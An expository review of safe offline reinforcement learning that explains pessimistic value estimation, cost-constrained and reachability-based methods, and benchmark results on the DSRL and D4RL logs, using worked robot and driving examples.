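Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second down a corridor too narrow to turn in, and its brakes slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop. If a wall is 0.6 metres ahead, the robot is in an infeasible state even though it hasn't hit anything yet. At half the speed, it would need only 0.25 metres to stop, and the same position would be feasible.

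If a supervisor grabs a fast-moving robot just before it collides and ends the run, the log contains no collision and no penalty. Training that treats this as an ordinary ending sets all later reward to zero, so the final action keeps its small reward for progress even though its true value is close to the full collision penalty. Training can instead treat the run as interrupted and estimate what would have followed, but the log has no action from the last state, so the critic has to extrapolate.

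Sometimes the supervisor steers the robot to safety and the recording continues. The log then contains a fast approach followed by a good outcome, which is misleading unless the policy also learns the rescue. Rescues are rare, so ordinary data can outweigh them in training as easily as it outweighs the harms they prevent.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* tested learning from the logs of 17 simulated tasks after the unsafe data had been removed, leaving no violations but some states close to them. Behaviour cloning exceeded the permitted harm on all 17 tasks. So did the 2024 feasibility paper's method, which is designed to recognise infeasible states. In a case study, a four-legged robot had to circle without crossing two boundaries. That method failed to identify which recorded states were infeasible, and its policy drifted across the boundaries.

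This seems to contradict Haroon and Fleming's good results from cloning only safe runs, probably because their filter discarded whole runs, including the approach to each violation, whereas states from which a violation was close or unavoidable were deliberately kept in these logs. The two experiments also used different tasks and limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Marking only infeasible states as dangerous would not be enough, because by then it is too late to act. Lipton and colleagues found that their danger predictor seemed not to help when it warned only in states where catastrophe was already inevitable. It worked better when it predicted danger further ahead, while the agent could still change course. Liu and Feng argue that training data should therefore include both crashes and near misses, in which the driver avoided a crash. A log that ends at every intervention records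 the dangerous approaches, but neither the crash nor how the robot could have avoided it.

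## First view: staying close to the recorded behaviour is enough

Many researchers think that a policy can avoid most harm without learning much about it, as long as it stays close to the behaviour in the log, because whoever produced the log usually had some competence. Physicians do not prescribe at random, for example, and a supervisor stops a robot before it hits a wall. A policy that stays close to their decisions benefits from their care, even if no harms are labelled.

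The usual tool is *pessimism*, which means deliberately lowering value estimates, or restricting actions, where the data are thin. Its main theoretical support is a short argument. Suppose that the estimate V̂(π) for a policy π is never above its true value V(π), and falls short of it by at most b(π). Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate. Then for any other policy π:

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi)-b(\pi)$$

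The first step holds because no estimate is too high, the second because π̂ has the highest estimate, and the third by the definition of b. If the log covers one good policy well, b is small for that policy, so π̂ is nearly as good. Poor coverage of reckless policies doesn't weaken this guarantee, because their estimates are never too high. Without pessimism, a single overestimated policy can be chosen over a better one.

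With pessimism, people also don't need to collect examples of harm. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical program that, without it, would first have to harm some patients to learn not to harm others.

### Four designs

Several of these methods differ mainly in which next actions may enter the Bellman update. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the target as:

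$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal{C}(s')}Q(s',a')$$

Ordinary Q-learning lets the permitted set C(s′) contain every action, including those with no data behind them.

**BCQ** (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) limits the set to actions that the behaviour policy might plausibly have taken. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed it as their remedy for extrapolation error. They train a generative model G on the log to produce actions that resemble the recorded ones for a given state. A second network, ξ, shifts each proposal by a small amount, and the critic chooses among the results:

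$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}Q\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_i\sim G(s)$$

If no robot in the log swerved left at full speed, BCQ's generative model G should almost never propose it, so an inflated value estimate for swerving does no damage. BCQ also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target, which discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

For small tasks without randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the tabular version of this idea does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The guarantee doesn't cover chance outcomes, which cause many rare harms. BCQ also needs an accurate model of the behaviour policy, which Mao and colleagues consider hard to obtain from varied real-world data. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a poor model might produce a path between the two,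 straight into the obstacle.

**CQL** (conservative Q-learning) lets the critic rate any action but lowers the estimates of actions that the policy favours more than the log does. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its training loss as:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

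The first term is the usual error against the Bellman target y. The second lowers estimates for actions drawn from the policy π and raises them for actions drawn from the log D. For a table, setting the derivative to zero shows the size of the correction:

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Here β(a|s) is the action's share of the recorded choices in that state. With α = 1, if the policy takes an action 90% of the time but the action makes up only 10% of the record, its estimate drops by 8 points. If the policy takes an action as often as it appears in the record, the estimate doesn't drop. For an unseen action, β is zero, so nothing in the loss keeps its estimate from falling, and the estimate falls until the policy stops choosing the action.

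The correction depends on how common an action is, not how good it is, so it also marks down rare but excellent recorded actions. The right α is also hard to find. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and each was best on some of their logs.

**IQL** (implicit Q-learning) computes its targets only from recorded actions. It trains a second function, V(s), as the reference value of a state, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. To fit V, it uses *expectile regression*, a form of averaging that gives more weight to values above the current estimate:

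$$L(V)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\;\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

Recorded actions with values above V(s) get weight τ, and those with values below it get weight 1 − τ. If half the recorded robots at the position near the shelf braked, worth 0, and half drove on, worth −10, then with τ = 0.5, V is the plain average, −5. V rises to −3 with τ = 0.7 and to −1 with τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action but cannot exceed it.

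A high τ thus removes most of the collision penalty from the estimates for earlier positions. This is right if the final policy brakes, but IQL trains that policy in a separate step, by imitating recorded actions weighted by their advantage. If the trained policy still sometimes drives on, the earlier estimates are too optimistic.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, notes that IQL is faster than CQL, which must sample unseen actions at every training step. But IQL has no explicit way to detect unfamiliar actions, and on patchy data its policy can end up close to a copy of the recorded behaviour. Mao and colleagues add that methods of this kind cannot find good actions missing from the log.

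**PEVI** (pessimistic value iteration) uses the number of records directly. Jin, Yang and Wang proposed it in 2021 for tasks with a fixed number of steps, so it needs no discount factor. It works backwards from the last step:

$$\hat Q_t(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The average reward r̂ and the transition frequencies P̂ come from the log, V̂ is the highest estimate at the next step, and n(s, a) counts how often the action appears in that state. The error of an average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so the deduction shrinks at the same rate, and four times as much data halves it. If c is large enough, the result is below the true value with high probability, as the argument for pessimism requires.

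Suppose that c is 10 at the patrol robot's fork, and that the log contains 100 uses of the detour and 400 of the shortcut. The detour's estimate falls from −1 to −2 and the shortcut's from −10 to −10.5. The untried route now starts at the lowest possible value instead of 0, so the robot takes the detour. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a closely related algorithm, VI-LCB, as the natural extension of this principle from one-off choices to sequences of decisions.

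Counts help little when speeds and angles are continuous, because almost no state-action pair occurs twice. Wanjari's method instead uses the average distance to the ten nearest recorded state-action pairs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with that distance.

### A recent refinement

Much current work tries to make pessimism less blunt. Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target. Instead of looking one step ahead and then relying on the critic, it follows the recorded run for several steps:

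$$G_i=r_i+\gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,Q\big(s_{i+1},\pi(s_{i+1})\big)+\lambda\,G_{i+1}\Big]$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on what happened next in the log rather than on the critic's estimate for the new policy. When λ = 0, the target is the ordinary one-step target. Kim and Oh used stretches of five steps.

Suppose the critic still rates the untested braking near the shelf at 0, and the policy would brake. A one-step target for "middle, straight on" is then 0, and the recorded crash has no effect on it. With λ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × −10) = −4.5, which includes half of the discounted penalty despite the unreliable estimate. But if the brakes do work, −4.5 is too low.

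In effect, CPQL values a mixture of the new policy and the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh proved that this mixture does at least as well as the behaviour policy if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. They tested CPQL on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, where a score of 0 means random actions and 100 means an expert. Over 15 locomotion logs, CPQL averaged 83.5, against 67.3 for CQL and 68.9 for IQL. It was also less sensitive to α. They acknowledge that one-step targets can be better when the recorded behaviour is poor, which makes sense because λ ties the estimates to that behaviour.

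### The lava grid

The most striking evidence for this view comes from Li and colleagues, who trained policies on deliberately wrong rewards. Their first example is a small grid where touching a key is worth +1 and touching lava is worth −1. The recorded runs are mediocre and do not cover the whole grid. Runs that touch lava stop early, while the others continue to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely.

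Li and colleagues tested three replacements for the true rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each reward, and the true reward with its sign reversed, so that lava gave +1 and the key −1. PEVI learned the same policy from all three versions, and that policy reached the key, while a behaviour clone failed.

The policy avoids lava because the log contains nothing after a lava step, and PEVI assumes the worst about whatever the log does not contain. Suppose 20 steps remain and each unrecorded step counts as −2. With reversed rewards, touching lava gives +1 and then −40, for a total of −39. Going to the key gives at worst −1 at each of the 20 steps, for a total of −20. The policy therefore goes to the key, even though the key's reward label is negative.

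Li and colleagues call this tendency to remain within the data a *survival instinct*. They show that a pessimistic algorithm in effect solves a constrained problem, even if nobody gave it a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

Here r̃ is the recorded reward, which may be wrong, and c_μ is 1 for any state-action pair that the data distribution μ never produces and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as a limit on harm, except that c_μ applies to unfamiliar state-action pairs rather than harmful ones.

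The constraint to stay close to the recorded behaviour applies to all future steps as well as the current one. A behaviour-cloned policy can take an action that appears in the data but leads, a few steps later, to states the data doesn't cover. A pessimistic critic gives those states a low value and passes it back to the earlier action, as it would a penalty.

### The theorem

Staying within the data is useful only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a *positive bias*, meaning that every policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. Informally, they prove that if an algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the data are positively biased and cover the best policy, then the learned policy will be close to the best one and will rarely leave the data, whichever of the considered reward labels it was trained on. The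 remaining error shrinks as pessimism and the amount of data increase.

Offline learning can therefore succeed with either a correct reward or favourable data. The theorem also implies that the learned policy will be safe with high probability if the data distribution contains only safe states and some safe policy stays within it. Li and colleagues tested this on benchmark logs with the costly steps removed, and the results were mixed.

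The proof relies on the fact that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does well on every reward function that matches the log where there are data, including functions that are extremely low elsewhere. One such function is the recorded reward minus a large penalty for leaving the data. Li and colleagues prove this property for nine algorithms, but not for CQL or IQL.

Ordinary ways of collecting data often produce positive bias. Expert data have it because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Another form is *length bias*, in which longer runs are better. It appears when a supervisor or a fall ends runs that are going badly. A policy that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible then imitates the good runs.

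### About 16,000 trained agents

Li and colleagues tested how far this extends beyond the grid. They trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, on 15 D4RL logs and 15 logs of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The five algorithms were CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and the decision transformer predicts actions that fit a requested total reward.

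The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC. A run ends if the hopper or the walker falls, but the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, cannot fall, so all its runs last 1,000 steps.

| Log | Recorded behaviour | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained controller | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, training history | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
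| Walker, half-trained controller | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, half-trained and expert mixed | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, the true reward favours staying upright and moving forward. The reversed reward penalises both, yet the policy trained on it scored twice as high as the recorded behaviour. This log has a strong length bias, with scores almost proportional to the length of the run.

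The logs of a controller's training contain many behaviours, including many ways to avoid falling. Staying within the data does not single out the good ones, and policies trained with any of the three wrong rewards did clearly worse than those trained with the true one. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data can worsen results when the reward is unreliable, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible.

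Wrong rewards failed most clearly on the mixed half-cheetah dataset, where ATAC with any wrong reward scored well below plain behaviour cloning. Every run in that dataset has the same length, so there is no length bias, and the data include both mediocre and expert running, so an agent can stay close to the data without running well. On the expert dataset every reward worked, because an agent that stays within the data can do little other than run like an expert.

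The robot-arm logs consist of 10 runs by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added. On a peg-insertion task, the clone succeeded in 58% of trials with new goals, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one. On a drawer-opening task, the clone reached 88%, while ATAC reached 72% with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards. The bias here depended on the researchers' choice to end each run at success and mark the goal as a state in which the agent could stay. In the original benchmark, successful and failed runs all last 500 steps, and the bias is generally absent.

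CQL and IQL were less robust. On the half-trained walker log, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0 with zero rewards. Missing data, rather than the wrong reward, may have caused this drop. In the wrong-reward versions of the hopper and walker logs, Li and colleagues had also removed the transitions in which the robot fell. When they removed those transitions but kept the true reward, CQL scored only 2.1. They suggest that its training became unstable without any marked endings.

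Removing the falls also affects what we can conclude from the successes. If the falls had stayed in, a policy could have fallen and still stayed within the data. The experiments therefore show that a policy can avoid a harm that is missing from its log, not that it can safely ignore the label on a harm that the log contains.

The tuning also helped the wrong-reward policies somewhat. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues chose the settings that control pessimism separately for each log and each reward label, by running trial policies in the simulator and keeping the best. Someone with only a log and a wrong reward could not do this. The results show that suitable settings existed, but not that anyone could have found them offline.

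### Safe behaviour without learning from penalties

With the true reward, ATAC's policy for the half-trained hopper log stayed upright for an average of 808 steps out of 1,000. With zero, random and reversed rewards, it stayed upright for between 998 and 1,000 steps, even though none of those rewards gave it an incentive to avoid falling.

This supports the view that staying close to the data can be enough. It also means that a good safety score on a benchmark does not by itself show that a method learned from the penalties. The method might score well because it processed the penalties correctly, or because the harmful runs were short and it avoided short runs. Results from a log in which harmful runs are as long as the others could help distinguish these explanations.

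Li and colleagues propose retraining each method on wrong rewards as a control. They turn the results into a measure of a dataset's bias:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}$$

Ĵ* is an estimate of the best achievable return, and the three J terms are the true returns of policies trained on zero, random and reversed rewards. If we take 100 as the best score, the measure is 100/8.5, or about 12, for the half-trained hopper log and 100/59, or about 1.7, for the mixed half-cheetah log. It is infinite if the worst of the three policies matches the best achievable return. In *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a summary of their work, Li, Misra and colleagues encourage researchers to compute the measure when they release a benchmark or interpret results on one. Computing it requires running the policies, so a log alone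 isn't enough, and the result describes a dataset only in combination with one algorithm.

### Data biased the wrong way

The same mechanism can work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in a dataset runs counter to what the user wants, offline learning may fail even with the correct reward. Suppose a hospital's records end when a patient recovers and goes home, and nobody marks this as a good outcome. The longest records then belong to the patients who stayed ill. A strongly pessimistic learner would treat recovery as leading to an unknown outcome and could favour treatments that keep patients in hospital.

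Li and colleagues also mention social prejudice in past decisions. If a lender's records contain almost no loans to some group, a pessimistic policy will avoid lending to that group because such loans are unfamiliar. They note that changing the reward labels does not easily correct this bias, for the same reason that reversing the hopper's reward did not make it fall.

### When the harm is missing from a familiar action

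Pessimism is much less useful against a harm that is missing from the log by chance. In the earlier example, the risky action gives a reward of 2 but causes damage worth −1,000 once in 1,000 uses, so its true average is 1, while the safe action always gives 1.5. Suppose the log contains 500 uses of each action and no damage.

PEVI deducts the same amount from both estimates because the two actions have equal counts. With c = 10, the deduction is 10/√500, or about 0.45, which leaves 1.55 for the risky action and 1.05 for the safe one. The policy still takes the risky action, and a larger c would not change that because it lowers both estimates equally. If the counts differed, a large enough c would make the policy choose the more common action, whether that was the risky one or the safe one.

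This is consistent with the theory. A valid deduction must allow for the largest possible penalty. If a loss of 1,000 is possible, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a deduction of about 55 at 95% confidence. The risky action's estimate is then −53, which is below its true value of 1, but the safe action's estimate is even lower, at −53.5. Such a bound can guarantee the safe choice only if the safe action's deduction falls below 0.5, which takes about 6 million recorded uses.

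The other designs do no better. BCQ's model generates both actions, since both are common, and BCQ selects the one with an estimated value of 2. IQL gives the risky action the higher advantage. CQL reduces the use of the risky action because it lowers the estimated value of any action that the policy takes more often than it appears in the log. With α = 1, the two estimates become equal when the policy takes the risky action 62.5% of the time. Raising α brings that share closer to 50%, but only because the risky action makes up 50% of the log.

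The safety result of Li and colleagues does not apply here either, because it requires that the process generating the data never produces unsafe states. This process causes damage once in 1,000 uses and happened not to do so in these 500. Nobody could tell from the log whether the process never causes damage or does so only rarely.

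## Second view: harm needs its own estimate and its own limit

A policy that stays close to the logged data also repeats the harm in it. If the data mixes careful and reckless drivers, staying close to it doesn't favor the careful ones. Some researchers therefore record harm as a signal separate from the reward, train a separate critic to predict it, and set a limit on the total.

Their main argument is that when reward and harm are combined into one number, a large enough reward can always outweigh the harm, and the amount of harm it outweighs can change even if nobody changes the safety settings. With a penalty of 10 per collision, raising a delivery robot's bonus for early arrival from 5 to 9 raises the added collision risk at which rushing is still worthwhile from 50% to 90%. With a separate limit on harm, a larger bonus doesn't change how much harm is permitted.

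The right penalty is also hard to find, even for researchers who can test each policy in a simulator. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used IQL to train policies for a simulated driving task. They subtracted a speeding penalty with weight 1 and a crash penalty with weight 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 from the reward, training a policy for each crash weight. None of these weights gave satisfactory safety, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations. This was one task and one learning method, so some weight may still work for another task or method.

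### Lagrange multipliers

The standard way to enforce a cost limit is to let the training procedure adjust the penalty weight. The weight is then called a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\;R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-l\big)$$

R(π) and C(π) are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and l is the limit. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and correcting λ with a step size η:

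$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-l)\big\}$$

The multiplier rises while the policy costs more than the limit and falls while it costs less. Take three driving styles and a limit of 10. The last three columns give the reward minus λ times the cost:

| Style | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 1.2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 2 | 60 | 57.6 | 54 |
| Brisk | 80 | 10 | 80 | 68 | 50 |
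| Fast | 100 | 30 | 100 | 64 | 10 |

At λ = 0 the best style is fast, whose cost exceeds the limit by 20. With η = 0.06, λ rises to 1.2 and brisk becomes the best choice. Its cost equals the limit, so λ stops moving. If λ had overshot to 3, the policy would have switched to slow and λ would have come back down.

At its final value, λ is an ordinary penalty weight. The method adds a way to find that weight, which requires the current policy's cost each time λ is corrected. Online, that cost can be measured by running the policy, but offline it has to be estimated with the cost critic.

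If the critic estimates the cost of driving fast at 8 instead of 30, the limit appears to be met, λ stays at 0, and the finished policy drives fast. If it instead estimates all three styles above 10, λ keeps rising and the policy becomes as cautious as the data allow. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why multipliers that work online often produce reckless or overcautious policies offline. Liu and colleagues add that small biases in value estimates rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning but can matter a great deal when there is a threshold. A reward critic mostly has to rank actions correctly, but a cost critic also has to get the level right. Underestimates are the bigger danger because training pushes the policy toward actions whose costs are underestimated.

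Another problem is that the reward critic, cost critic, policy and λ train at the same time, and each depends on the others. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* warns that minor errors can spread among them and destabilise training. The resulting policy also works for only one limit. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the limit requires full retraining, and that when there are several limits, the constraints can pull a shared network in conflicting directions.

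### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

The simplest offline method combines a cost limit with a requirement to stay close to the behaviour policy. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two requirements can conflict. If half the recorded drivers were fast and half slow, with the costs in the table above, a policy that matches their proportions has an expected cost of 16 and so cannot meet a limit of 10.

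Deleting the fast drivers' runs would resolve the conflict but discard useful data. A driver who takes corners recklessly may still provide the best example of how to drive on a straight road. Xu and colleagues want the policy to combine safe pieces of different runs, which researchers call *stitching*.

The conflict arises only if we measure closeness by how often each action occurs. A rule that only forbids unseen actions would let the policy drive slowly every time. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) takes this approach by treating unseen actions as unsafe. It has three steps.

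It begins by raising the estimated cost of unseen actions above the limit. The cost critic Q_c minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

Here y_c is the usual Bellman target, computed from costs instead of rewards, and ν produces unseen actions. To find them, Xu and colleagues train a network that compresses recorded actions into short codes. They then sample actions from the current policy and treat those with unusual codes as unseen. The weight α grows until the estimated cost of these actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

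The next step changes the reward critic, so that value flows back only from actions within the limit:

$$Q_r(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbf 1\{Q_c(s',a')\le l\}\;Q_r(s',a')\Big]$$

The indicator **1**{Q_c ≤ l} equals 1 if the estimated cost Q_c is within the limit l and 0 otherwise. The high reward of a shortcut that is likely to end in a collision therefore no longer raises the estimated value of the decisions before it. Finally, the policy learns to choose actions with a high value of **1**{Q_c ≤ l} · Q_r, so the cost limit also applies to its own choices.

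CPQ does not use a multiplier because raising the harm estimates for unseen actions also raises them for recorded actions near the edge of the data. In early experiments, Xu and colleagues multiplied these distorted estimates by λ, and the policies did not learn well. The filter is less sensitive to the distortion because it only checks whether an estimate exceeds the limit. It can still exclude a safe recorded action if similar actions are missing from the log.

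The filter can also fail when rewards are negative, because multiplying by the indicator gives every barred action a value of 0. Xu and colleagues define rewards as non-negative, so for them 0 is the worst possible value. But at the patrol robot's fork, the detour is worth −1 and the shortcut −10. If the cost critic correctly bars the shortcut, the filter raises its value from −10 to 0, and the robot takes it. One remedy is to replace the 0 with the lowest possible return. Another is to shift all rewards above zero, but in tasks that can end early, this may change which policy is best.

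### The worst future violation instead of the total

Some harms should never happen, which suggests a cost limit of zero. A critic that adds up costs handles this limit poorly. Costs are never negative, so a perfectly safe state has a value of exactly 0, but a network's estimate will almost never be exactly 0. If the critic predicts 0.2, nobody can tell whether the state is slightly dangerous or the estimate is slightly off.

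*Reachability* methods, which come from control theory, replace the sum with the worst violation that lies ahead. They use a function h(s) that is positive in a state that breaks the safety rule and zero or negative elsewhere. FISOR, the method proposed in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, learns this value:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{t}\;h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

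The formula takes the largest h along each policy's run, then the smallest of these values across all policies. If the result is zero or negative, some policy can avoid every violation from this state, so the state is feasible. A positive result means every policy will eventually violate the rule.

The update rule resembles the Bellman update, with a maximum in place of a sum:

$$Q_h(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\max\big\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\big\}$$

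V_h(s′) is the lowest Q_h among the actions available in the next state. To avoid underestimates from unseen actions, FISOR approximates this minimum from recorded actions only, using IQL's expectile regression reversed to approach a minimum instead of a maximum.

Suppose again that a robot is heading for a shelf, but its brakes can no longer stop it from the near position. Let h be −1 in safe states and 25 in a collision, and let γ be 0.9. At the near position, every action leads to the collision, so the value is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 25 = 22.4. This value is positive, so the state is infeasible even though the robot has not hit anything yet. At the middle position, driving on gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 22.4 = 20.06, while braking leads to a safe stop and gives −1. The position takes the lower value, so it is feasible, but only if the robot brakes.

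The discount factor limits how many steps ahead this test can detect a violation. With these numbers, a state whose unavoidable violation is k steps away has a value of 26γ^k − 1. With γ = 0.9, this value turns negative at k = 31, so the method would label the state safe even though a violation is unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, this happens at k = 325. The theory therefore requires γ to approach 1.

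FISOR then trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with weights that depend on the sign:

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\big(\alpha_1A_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbf 1\{Q_h(s,a)\le 0\}&\text{if }V_h(s)\le 0\\[2pt]\exp\big(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)\big)&\text{if }V_h(s)>0\end{cases}$$

In feasible states, the policy copies the actions with the best reward advantage A_r among those that keep the robot safe. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and copies the actions that most reduce the coming violation, as measured by A_h = Q_h − V_h. Both critics can finish training without using the policy, so there is no multiplier to balance.

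Both parts matter in experiments. When FISOR used a sum of costs instead of the worst-violation value, reward fell on all eight tasks tested, and two policies exceeded the limit. Without the rule for infeasible states, five of six navigation policies exceeded the limit, whereas all six had met it with the rule. Robots do end up in infeasible states, and a policy that has never learned to leave them tends to stay there.

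*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, a successor to FISOR that keeps the sign test but changes how the policy learns. FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors in the critics, so a few overrated actions can dominate training. FOCAL instead shifts each copied action slightly, toward higher reward in feasible states and toward smaller violations in infeasible ones, as estimated by the corresponding critic. FOCAL is also much faster. It took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a simulated walker, while FISOR took about 18 seconds because its policy refines random noise into an action over many small steps.

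### The DSRL benchmark

Most of these methods share one test, the collection of logs by Liu and colleagues known as DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). Its 38 tasks come from three simulators:

- **Safety-Gymnasium** has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a simple robot or a car navigates, pushes objects, presses buttons or drives in circles. In most of these, as *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) describes them, it must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot must respect a speed limit.
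- **Bullet-Safety-Gym** has eight shorter tasks in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs or circles within bounds.
- **MetaDrive** has nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic density.

Liu and colleagues produced the logs by training agents online under many limits on harm and keeping more than 75,000 varied runs. The data therefore contain a lot of harm, which makes DSRL a better test of frequent violations than of rare ones.

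Reward scores are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. The cost score is the policy's average cost per run divided by the limit, and a policy passes if this score is at most 1. The standard limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators, according to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Results are usually averaged over the three limits, but several papers use a single, stricter limit, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

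### What safety costs in reward

The first results for methods built on a cost critic were poor. Liu and colleagues found that these methods were too risky on some tasks and too cautious on others. On one button-pressing task, CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit. On the driving tasks, its cost was close to zero, but so was its reward.

The FOCAL paper compares several methods on 26 tasks, with limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost relative to the limit:

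| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

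On average, BCQ with a multiplier was no safer than a clone that ignored costs. FISOR and FOCAL passed every task. On the Bullet tasks, FISOR cut the clone's cost by 99% but lost almost half of its reward, while FOCAL lost a quarter. Both lost little reward on the driving tasks.

Some of the passes are weaker evidence than they seem. On the swimming task, FISOR had no violations, but its reward was −0.04, slightly below that of the worst recorded run. FOCAL's average cost on one navigation task was 0.65, but the spread across its three training runs implies that one of them had a cost almost twice the limit. Where the tasks overlap, the older methods' scores are identical to those in the 2024 FISOR paper, so they are not a new test of those methods.

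The table omits cloning only the safe runs, the baseline that did best in Haroon and Fleming's tests. Hu and colleagues include this baseline when they evaluate a new method, QPT, on all 38 tasks with a limit of 10. QPT is a sequence model that predicts actions from the recent history, a target reward and a target cost. A reward critic and a cost critic guide its training. When it runs, it proposes several actions and, among those within the remaining cost target, takes the one with the highest estimated reward.

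QPT passed all 38 tasks, and a policy cloned from the safe runs passed 37. They differed mainly in reward. QPT averaged 0.71 on the driving tasks against 0.36 for the clone, 0.42 against 0.36 on Safety-Gymnasium, and 0.62 against 0.58 on the Bullet tasks. On one button task, QPT passed with a cost of 0.99 and a reward of −0.33, which was far below that of the worst recorded run and below the clone's −0.01.

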